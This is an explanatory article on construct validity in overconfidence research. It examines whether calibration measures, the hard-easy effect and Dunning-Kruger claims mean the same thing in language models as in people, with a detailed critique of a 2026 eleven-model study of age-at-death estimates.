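# Do Human Overconfidence Tests Measure the Same Thing in Language Models?

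## Overconfidence tests, their measures and the idea of construct validity

In psychology, overconfidence means being surer than one's record justifies. Researchers usually measure it with a quiz in which people answer questions and state how sure they are of each answer. They then compare the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. A group that reports 85% confidence on average and gets 70% right is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Psychologists have run such quizzes for more than half a century, and researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, since at least 2022.

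Language models often score much as people do on overconfidence tests, with confidence well above accuracy, and papers that report this tend to describe it in human terms, such as having a bias or not knowing what one knows. The score is calculated the same way for both, but it may not measure the same thing. A person's 85% confidence presumably has something to do with a feeling of knowing, while a model's could owe more to the wording of the prompt or to the answer scale. Psychologists treat such doubts as questions of construct validity, and they have been arguing about how to settle them since the 1950s.

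### The quiz and its variants

In a classic overconfidence test from 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants picked an option and then gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. The scale starts at 50% because someone with no idea still has an even chance. Participants' confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy.

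A single answer can't show overconfidence. A person who is 90% sure and wrong may have been reasonable, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. Overconfidence appears only over many questions, when the answers given with 90% confidence are right, say, 75% of the time. Psychologists use "calibration" to mean agreement between confidence and the proportion of correct answers, so a well-calibrated person's 80% answers are right 80% of the time.

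Another design asks people to estimate their total score after a quiz, such as how many of ten questions they got right, instead of rating their confidence in each answer. The same person, on the same quiz, can look overconfident by one method and realistic by the other. In experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in the early 1990s, people whose confidence in single answers was too high did not systematically overestimate how many they had got right.

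*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) traced much of the confusion in this literature to using one word for three different things. *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three questions right believes she got five. *Overplacement* is believing one outperformed others by more than one really did. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

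Their formula for overplacement subtracts the real difference between two people from the believed one:

$$\text{overplacement} = (E[X_i] - E[X_j]) - (x_i - x_j)$$

Here $E[X_i]$ is the score a person expects for herself, $E[X_j]$ is the score she expects for someone else, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the actual scores. Suppose she expects 8 for herself and 6 for the other person, and the actual scores are 9 and 8. She overplaces herself by one point, (8 − 6) − (9 − 8), but underestimates her own score by one point, so whether she is overconfident depends on the measure.

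The absinthe design cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that she picked the right option overrates both her performance and the precision of her knowledge, and no response on the scale can show one without the other. If she were too sure that her answer was wrong, she would be too sure that the other option was right, and should have picked it. This matters because the design is so common. By Moore and Healy's count, 64% of empirical overconfidence studies looked at overestimation, and roughly 74% of those used ratings of single answers. Most tests of language models copy this design.

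Their own experiment avoided the problem by asking about whole quizzes. Eighty-two participants at Carnegie Mellon University each took 18 ten-question quizzes. For each quiz, they assigned probabilities to the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Each forecast paid $1 + 2p - w$ dollars, where $p$ is the probability placed on the actual score and $w$ is the sum of the squares of all eleven probabilities. This rule pays the most on average for honest reporting. Participants averaged 8.86 on easy quizzes and estimated their scores at 8.64, while on hard quizzes they averaged 0.71 and estimated 1.50. This is a case of the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence on hard questions shrinks or reverses on easy ones.

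### Putting numbers on confidence

For single answers, write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over $N$ answers,

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

A negative value is underconfidence. Because this is a difference between two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Machine-learning researchers mostly prefer the expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin before averaging:

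$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a respondent's right answers from the wrong ones. Neither measure captures it, so researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and a score of 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one. Psychologists also use meta-d′, which takes account of how good the respondent is at the task.

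Three imaginary judges, who each answer the same ten questions and get seven right, show how far these numbers can drift apart.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 right answers | 70% each | 100% each | 50% on five, 90% on two |
| Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | 70% each | 90% each | 90% each |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 97% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 27 points | 0 |
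| ECE | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which answers to double-check. Judge B is badly overconfident, but someone who knew B's habits could discard every answer B marked 90% and have no mistakes left. Judge C has the same overconfidence score as A, zero, but only because C's severe underconfidence on five answers cancels C's severe overconfidence on the other five.

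Judge A's good calibration is also partly luck. If A keeps writing 70% on a harder quiz and gets four right, A is overconfident by 30 points, though nothing about A has changed.

### Two places to read a model's confidence

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Researchers can therefore measure confidence in two quite different ways, from the token probabilities or from the confidence the model expresses in its text.

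The first is stated confidence (also known as verbalized confidence), the number or phrase that a model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. The second is token probability, the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. When an answer has several tokens, researchers have to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

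When a language model states "95%" as its confidence, it generates that number as tokens, and other digits also had some probability, such as an 8 in place of the 9. Reporting only the stated number discards these probabilities, so *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities.

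The two readings need not agree. Token probability measures how likely a particular string is to come next, so a correct answer can score low because the probability is divided among "Paris", "The capital is Paris" and every other phrasing. It also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The answers had a mean token score of .149 right after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. The ordering of the answers also changed, with the average AUROC rising from .568 to .757, compared with .702 for stated confidence.

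Kim and Kang's result makes it hard to treat token probability as what the model "really" believes and stated confidence as a distorted report of it, at least without specifying which of the many token probabilities is meant. Stated confidence also does not seem to be mainly a report of token probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Six measures based on token probability together explained only 10% of the variance in its stated confidence, while the model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. Both kinds of confidence still helped predict whether answers were correct, with an AUROC of .75 for average token probability and .71 for stated confidence.

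It is not settled whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes the record as mixed. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found large models reasonably well calibrated in aggregate. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence could beat token-based measures in chat models, but in 2024 Xiong and colleagues found stated confidence systematically too high. Newer results lean against stated confidence, though not uniformly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same items and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. One of the models, the small Gemma-3-4B, got under 16% of its answers right, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two measures on a multiple-choice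 knowledge exam given to seven models. In African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, but in English the two were essentially equal.

Comparisons like these depend on access to token probabilities, and that access has narrowed. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how developers could get the log-probability of every output token, along with up to five alternatives at each position. A later thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that users of GPT-5 models could expect, which states that reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) do not support the feature. Kumaran and colleagues say that most deployed models do not expose these probabilities, so the side-by-side evidence comes largely from open models. Kim and Kang mainly tested five models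 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ran a check on larger ones with up to 72 billion. They ran the newest of the five, Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, with its reasoning mode off. It is unclear how far their results apply to the strongest commercial systems of late 2026.

### What would make the score mean something

Cronbach and Meehl's (1955) *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* gave the classic account of how to justify an interpretation of a test score. They imagined a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. In the example, the test also correlates .68 with an existing anxiety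 scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results support the anxiety interpretation and make the ambition interpretation look implausible.

The same distinction applies to research on model confidence. A company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human checker needs to know only that low stated confidence goes with errors, and it can check this by computing the AUROC on its own kind of question. A researcher who writes that a model shares a human bias, or lacks insight into its own knowledge, is making a claim about a construct and needs evidence that the test measures that construct.

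Later theorists applied validity to the interpretation of test scores rather than to the test itself. The US professional standards for testing, quoted by Shepard (2016) in *Evaluating test validity*, define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways an interpretation can fail. The test can be too narrow and leave out part of the attribute, as when one set of trivia questions is used to measure all of self-knowledge. Or the scores can reflect things unrelated to the attribute, such as response sets, which are habits of answering like always choosing the top of the scale or, in Judge A's case, always answering 70%.

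Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure in which researchers write out the inferences that lead from the responses to the conclusion and check each one, with bolder conclusions needing more support. For a model, the first claim might be that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 20 points on a particular set of a thousand questions under a particular prompt, which needs only arithmetic. Claiming that the gap would appear with other questions and prompts needs more data. Claiming that the gap is the bias psychologists find in people needs an argument that the same sort of thing produced it, and papers tend not to offer one. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) criticizes the studies of model metacognition it reviews because they all assumed the confidence data was interpretable without screening it first.

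*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues for a stricter view, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validating a test requires studying the process that leads from the attribute to the response, rather than correlations with other tests. This standard is hard to meet in human psychology, where most of that process can't be observed. It may be more practical for models, since researchers can alter a model's internal activity and observe how its stated confidence changes. But the first condition, that the attribute exists, is harder to establish for models. People undoubtedly have some sense of whether they know something, while part of the dispute about models is whether they have anything that deserves the same name.

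Arguments about model confidence often mix up three questions that need separate evidence: whether the score is reliable, whether it reflects the attribute the test is meant to measure, and whether it means the same thing in people and in models.

Reliability is consistency. If a trivial change to the prompt changes the score, there is little point in interpreting it. But a test can be reliable without being valid, since a model that writes 95% after every answer is perfectly reliable. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were acceptably stable under small rewordings but less stable when the options appeared in reverse order, and the scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks.

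It is harder to establish that the score reflects the attribute, because a model can score well by accident. A model that always writes 95% will look perfectly calibrated on any test where it gets 95% right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) raises this concern about people, whose metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking) can seem high because the task was easy. It adds that models' results can also be sensitive to the prompt template and to quirks of a particular benchmark.

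Psychometricians say a test has measurement invariance across two populations when the same score stands for the same level of the attribute in both. *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics* points out that, without evidence of invariance, a difference between groups may come from the attribute, from how the test works in each group, or from both. Similar scores are no easier to interpret. Students and a model might both be overconfident by 15 points, the students because they half-remember things and the model because it rarely gives a confidence rating below 80.

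Psychologists normally test invariance statistically, on large samples from each group. It is not obvious what would count as a sample of language models, since a thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to a thousand people. Jung and colleagues treated each model as an individual and left out factor analysis, a standard tool for this sort of work, because they saw no clear way to build the sample it requires. Two other kinds of evidence therefore matter more: experiments that change the test conditions and check whether scores shift as the theory predicts, and direct study of the processes behind the responses. Messick thought both were especially revealing even when the test takers are people.

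## The hard-easy effect in eleven models

Psychologists have varied the difficulty of confidence tests for about fifty years and know roughly how difficulty affects people's scores. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions when they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident when they did better than that. In 2026 a team that included Don Moore, co-author of *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in eleven language models.

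Psychologists don't agree that the hard-easy effect in people is a bias, and some of them think the arithmetic of the test produces most of it. The models may therefore show the same effect without having picked up a human bias.

### Explanations of the human effect

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. In their theory, people who don't know which of two German cities is larger look for a cue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top league. In West Germany in the 1988–89 season, that cue pointed to the larger city in 91% of the pairs where it applied. Someone who has learned this frequency from experience will be about 91% confident, and well calibrated if the quiz uses a fair sample of cities. But quiz writers like questions on which the obvious cue fails. One example,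 from Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, is whether Rome or New York is further north. Most people are surprised that it is Rome. A quiz full of such questions lowers accuracy without lowering confidence.

If this is right, both overconfidence and the hard-easy effect should vanish when researchers draw the questions at random. Brenner and colleagues replied that neither vanishes. Among about 25 data sets with randomly drawn questions, the five with accuracy of 65% or less all showed overconfidence, by 7 points on average, and the four with accuracy above 78% all showed underconfidence, by 5 points.

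Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, had more data, from 95 groups of people who answered hand-picked questions and 35 groups who answered randomly drawn ones. Confidence averaged 73% in both cases, but accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones. When they compared only hard quizzes with the same 65% accuracy, overconfidence was still 10 points for hand-picked questions and 5 for random ones. Selection seems to explain some of the overconfidence, but not all of it.

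Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, pointed to random error, modelling stated confidence as a true judgment plus noise. Suppose someone's underlying confidence is 85% but the number she writes varies between 75% and 95%. Her 95% answers will include many for which her underlying confidence was 85%, so fewer than 95% of them will be right, and she will look overconfident at the top of the scale. If researchers instead group answers by objective probability and average the confidence people report at each level, the same data can show underconfidence. Brenner and colleagues objected that average confidence minus average accuracy doesn't depend on which variable goes on which axis. Noise can bend a calibration curve, but it doesn't change average confidence if the errors above and below the true judgment cancel out.

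Near the ends of the scale, though, noise can't go equally in both directions. Someone who is certain can only report too little confidence, and on a scale that starts at 50%, someone who is guessing can only report too much. Easy quizzes have more certain answers and hard quizzes have more guesses, so errors in using the scale are enough to produce some hard-easy effect.

Juslin and colleagues also described an artifact that comes from using accuracy twice. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a group that gets a lucky run of questions has higher accuracy and therefore lower overconfidence. Plotting overconfidence against accuracy gives a downward slope even if everyone is perfectly calibrated. In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point of accuracy. After they corrected for both artifacts, the drop was 0.20 points and no longer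 statistically significant. They warned that applying one correction on top of another could compound any mistakes.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect has to appear. Write $d$ for the proportion correct on a test and $f$ for the mean confidence. Across a series of tests, accuracy and overconfidence have the covariance

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(d, f) - \operatorname{var}(d)$$

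and a negative value is a hard-easy effect. The value is negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, which is the normal case. It is always negative for people whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions, such as the student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. It is also negative for someone whose confidence is exactly right on every question, because luck makes the proportion correct vary more than confidence does. Merkle concluded that an effect which both perfect and terrible judges show can't tell researchers how anyone arrives at a confidence judgment.

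Some researchers still look for a cause in people's thinking. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people solve anagrams at rising levels of difficulty and state their chances of passing each level. The participants were underconfident about the easy but unfamiliar first level and overconfident about the harder ones. The researchers propose that people who are unsure of their first estimate imagine the case against it, which lowers the estimate when success is likely and raises it when success is unlikely. This explanation requires a person who has doubts, while the statistical explanations require only stated confidence that responds too little to difficulty, which a language model could easily produce.

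### Six question sets

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared five models that their makers market for reasoning (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) with six "chat" models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). All eleven date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. On most of the question sets, the researchers asked each model for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was correct, or a probability for each option if the question was multiple choice.

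Over all six question sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Weighting the paper's figures for each set by its number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, also a nine-point gap. The eleven models' average results varied from set to set.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Multiple-choice questions on a reading passage | 94% | −12 points |
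| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | +7 points |
| HaluEval-QA | Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | +17 points |

The nine-point gap depends heavily on this mix of datasets. BoolQ and HaluEval supplied about two thirds of the questions. With SciQ and SAT-EN alone, the models would have appeared underconfident overall.

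The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, as people would be. But overconfidence did not consistently rise with difficulty. LifeEval was harder than the logic puzzles but produced less than a third as much overconfidence. The sets also differ in subject and format, and accuracy isn't measured the same way on all of them. On HaluEval, accuracy was the share of supplied answers that were true, which the researchers set at 52%. A model that gave every true answer 100% confidence and every false one 0% would still be scored as 52% accurate.

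The average for the logic puzzles doesn't describe any of the models. Four of them got at least 95% right, the other seven got between 29% and 45%, and all of the net overconfidence came from those seven. Data cleaning also affected the puzzles more than any other set. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 puzzles.

### Guessing an age at death

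Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the rest of the task the same. In one example, the model guesses how old an American man who has lived to at least 25 will be when he dies. It then rates how certain it is that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. The 808 questions vary the person's sex, the age already reached and the margin of error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

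Nobody has to die for the researchers to score an answer. US Social Security life tables give the chance of dying at each age, so for a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years the true probability of success is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached the stated age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The sum is the share of such people who die within $r$ years of the guess. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question, and Michael and colleagues measure difficulty as one minus the score for that guess.

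With a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

The pooled figures look more like numbers squeezed towards the middle of the scale than like overprecision, which means being too sure where the truth lies. Overprecision doesn't explain this pattern, because a model that thought lifespans clustered more tightly around its guess than they do would be overconfident at every margin, including 20 years.

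LifeEval avoids two of the problems in the human studies. Nobody picked its questions for being surprising, so Gigerenzer and colleagues' explanation of the effect doesn't apply. Luck can't create the effect either, because each score is a probability from the tables rather than a count of right and wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated judge would therefore show no hard-easy effect on LifeEval, although one does in Merkle's analysis.

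Noise near the ends of the scale could still contribute, because when the true probability is about 10%, an error can raise the stated number by 90 points but lower it by only 10. But the errors would have to be very large to turn 9.6% into an average of 34.2%. Average overconfidence also depends on the choice of margins. With more 20-year questions, it would have been lower, and perhaps negative, so the change in overconfidence with difficulty is more informative than the average.

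### What the slopes mean

For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a regression of overconfidence on difficulty and took a higher slope to mean a stronger hard-easy effect. The slope averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest slope (0.053) and Claude Haiku 3 the highest (0.996). The paper doesn't work out what a slope of a given size implies, but it can be derived with a little algebra.

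Let $D$ be the difficulty of a question, so the best achievable score is $1-D$. The average ceiling was 56.8%, and ten of the eleven models averaged within four points of it. (Llama 3.1 8B fell about eight points short.) A model's score is therefore roughly $1-D-g$, where $g$ is a small shortfall that can be treated as constant. If the model states confidence $c$, then

$$\text{overconfidence} = c - (1-D-g) = D + (c+g-1)$$

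If the model writes the same number every time, everything inside the last pair of brackets is constant, so overconfidence rises with difficulty at a slope of 1.

A model that always states 80% confidence and makes the best available guess is underconfident by 15 points on a question where that guess has a 95% chance of being right, and overconfident by 70 points where the chance is 10%. This looks like a large hard-easy effect, even though the model's confidence is the same on both questions.

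More generally, if stated confidence rises by $\beta$ points for every one-point rise in the achievable score, the slope is $1-\beta$. So the slope measures how much of the change in difficulty is not reflected in stated confidence. In research on people, Juslin and colleagues similarly pointed out that if confidence ratings don't vary with accuracy, overconfidence falls by one point for every point that accuracy rises. Merkle credits Wallsten with showing in 1996 that a constant confidence rating can produce a hard-easy effect.

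The table lists the eleven models in order of slope. The last column gives the share of replies that Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, classified as clearly using specific values from life tables.

| Model | Group | Mean stated confidence | Slope | Clear use of table values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
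| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 64% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 50% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 60% | 0.604 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 64% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 60% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 80% | 0.996 | 0% |

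Claude Haiku 3's slope means that its stated confidence hardly responded to difficulty. A model that wrote 80% after every guess would have got almost the same result. Haiku's ECE is also consistent with a fixed response. A model that always gives one number puts all its answers in one confidence bin, so its ECE equals its average overconfidence, and for Haiku both were 27 points. This doesn't prove that the response was fixed, because the two figures also match when confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, and numbers that varied at random would also give a slope near 1. But in either case, the model with the strongest human-like hard-easy effect seems to be the one whose confidence had least to do with the question.

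A fixed response can also have an ECE of zero, as Judge A's did in the first section, but its slope on LifeEval would still be about 1.

Michael and colleagues also report how closely stated confidence tracked the true probability of being correct. The correlation averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Correlation can be high even when confidence barely changes. If a model's confidence rose from 60% to 65% as the true probability rose steadily from 10% to 95%, the correlation could be a perfect 1, but the slope would be about 0.94. The reasoning models did well on both measures, so their confidence moved in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

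The label "reasoning" doesn't fully explain the difference. The study counts Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but Flash has a lower slope than Claude Sonnet 4. Without Flash, the chat average would be 0.84. Newer models don't steadily improve either, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. These eleven models are a poor basis for guessing the slopes of late-2026 models.

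### What LifeEval leaves open

In most confidence tests, respondents have to work out which questions are hard. In LifeEval, the prompt reveals the difficulty, because a guess is obviously more likely to be within 20 years of the right answer than within 1. A low slope shows that a model can turn a stated margin into a sensible probability, but the model may still be unable to tell which of its own answers are doubtful.

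Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. On LifeEval, its average confidence was 50%, slightly below its score of 54%, and its slope was fairly low. On HaluEval, where the prompt presented the supplied answers as the model's own, its average confidence in them was 96%, but only 52% were true.

The uncertainty in LifeEval also lies in the world, not in the model's knowledge. Someone who had memorized the life tables still couldn't say when a particular 25-year-old man will die. If a model guesses 78 with a margin of 5 years, the correct confidence is the share of such men who die between 73 and 83, and the researchers could have asked for that share without mentioning the model's guess. The absinthe question from the first section has a fixed answer, so the only uncertainty is about what the respondent knows. People might answer that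 question from a feeling of knowing or not knowing, but it is hard to see how such a feeling would help in estimating how widely lifespans vary.

The prompt's wording may also have encouraged a fixed response. The system prompt asks for the probability that "your answer is correct" and mentions the range only later, when it describes the output format. The question itself asks about the margin, but a weaker model might have followed the earlier instruction and rated the guess in general. If so, its high slope would partly reflect how well it followed the prompt.

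The life tables are public, so they were probably in many models' training data. Michael and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this and then had Claude Sonnet 4 classify all 8,261 replies. Claude rated the evidence that a model had used actual table values as strong in 22% of replies, weak in 27% and absent in 51%. These signs were most common among models with low slopes. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have the two lowest slopes, clearly used table values in about 71% of their replies. In those replies, good calibration might come largely from recalling the right numbers and adding them up.

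When Michael and colleagues kept only the replies with no such evidence, the average slopes barely changed, at 0.197 for the reasoning models and 0.728 for the chat models. But this left just 45 replies from DeepSeek-R1, 36 from o3 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The reasoning group's result therefore comes mainly from the two Claude Sonnet models. Their results are good evidence that a model can follow difficulty without visibly reciting the tables, since Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.177 over 692 replies. The check can't rule out that a model had learned the figures and used them without mentioning them.

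Michael and colleagues also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged, with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had set no rule in advance for scoring them. They don't break this number down by question set. Eleven models answering 7,514 questions would give more than 80,000 replies, so dropping 54 can hardly have changed the averages. Still, it is awkward for a study of confidence to discard replies because they expressed doubt in words, since in a person those might be the most informative answers in the data.

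### The case for a parallel with people

Michael and colleagues argue that the resemblance to people is real and is evidence about what causes the effect. They call the finding of a hard-easy effect in AI novel, although Xu and colleagues had given models quizzes of varying difficulty in 2025. They attribute the effect to stated confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy in both people and models. When a task gets harder, accuracy drops more than confidence does, so overconfidence grows. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the same argument about people and notes that it applies whenever the correlation between people's performance and their estimates of it is below 1.

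Michael and colleagues are careful not to say that models feel certain or flatter themselves, and they describe regression to the mean as the most parsimonious explanation of the human effect. But this explanation makes the parallel between humans and models weak. If it works for anything whose confidence imperfectly tracks its accuracy, then finding the effect in a model shows only that the model belongs to this very large class, which also includes the stuck thermometer.

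Michael and colleagues offer two further reasons that go beyond statistics. Anyone who can be wrong lacks some relevant knowledge without being aware of it, and they suggest that the same is true of AI systems facing unfamiliar questions. This could well explain overconfidence on the logic puzzles, but LifeEval is a poor test of it, because the question makes it obvious that the main thing the respondent doesn't know is the date of death.

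Their other reason is about remedies. People become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong or what information they lack, and the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better calibrated. Michael and colleagues call this a striking parallel. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to a fair test of it. R1's slope was 0.053 and V3's was 0.782, but R1 also made clear use of table values in 71.5% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for V3. The extra reasoning may have helped by giving R1 room to recall the tables and do the arithmetic, which is different from a person thinking of reasons for doubt. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fits their account better, though the study has no matching chat model to compare it with.

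Even a close match between models and people would be hard to interpret. Across Juslin and colleagues' 95 groups with hand-picked questions, the slope against difficulty was 0.72, almost identical to the chat models' 0.732. But the human slope compares different people taking different quizzes, usually on a confidence scale that starts at 50%, and luck in the accuracy scores inflates it. The models' slope comes from each model answering questions across the whole range of difficulty, with the effect of luck removed. Michael and colleagues didn't give LifeEval to any people, so their study can't show whether a person's confidence would follow the margin closely, as DeepSeek-R1's does, or barely move, as Claude Haiku 3's does.

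## Claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate how well they did. It resembles the hard-easy effect, but it is a difference between weak and strong performers on the same test rather than between hard and easy tests. Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999, after testing undergraduates on logic, grammar and humor. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

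Kruger and Dunning explained the effect by proposing that doing well and recognizing good work take the same skill. Someone with a poor grasp of grammar writes bad sentences and can't see what is wrong with them. Researchers have reported the effect in language models too, since at least 2023, when *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* looked for it. Their evidence is mostly that inaccurate models state high confidence, which does little to show whether Kruger and Dunning's explanation applies.

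### The dispute about people

In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that the pattern can arise without a special deficit in the unskilled. Overestimation is a student's estimate minus her score, and researchers plot it against that same score. As with the slopes on LifeEval, overestimation shrinks as scores rise whenever estimates go up by less than a point for each extra point of score, which is regression to the mean. Most people also think they are better than average, which raises everyone's estimate.

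Suppose students place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and their estimates rise by only 0.1 points for each point of actual rank. Students at the 12th percentile will place themselves at about the 61st, and students at the 88th at about the 69th. The first estimate is very close to what Kruger and Dunning found for the lowest scorers, but the weak students in this example have no less insight than the strong ones, because everyone's estimates follow the same nearly flat line.

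Luck in the test scores causes some of the regression, as it can in the hard-easy effect. Kruger, Dunning and colleagues later corrected for unreliable scores and still found that the weakest students overestimated themselves. Their correction accounts for luck, but estimates can follow ability loosely for other reasons. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) therefore tested for a deficit specific to low performers. If unskilled people have less insight into their ability, their estimates should vary more, and the line relating estimates to ability should be flatter at the low end. They found little sign of either in 929 people who took an intelligence test.

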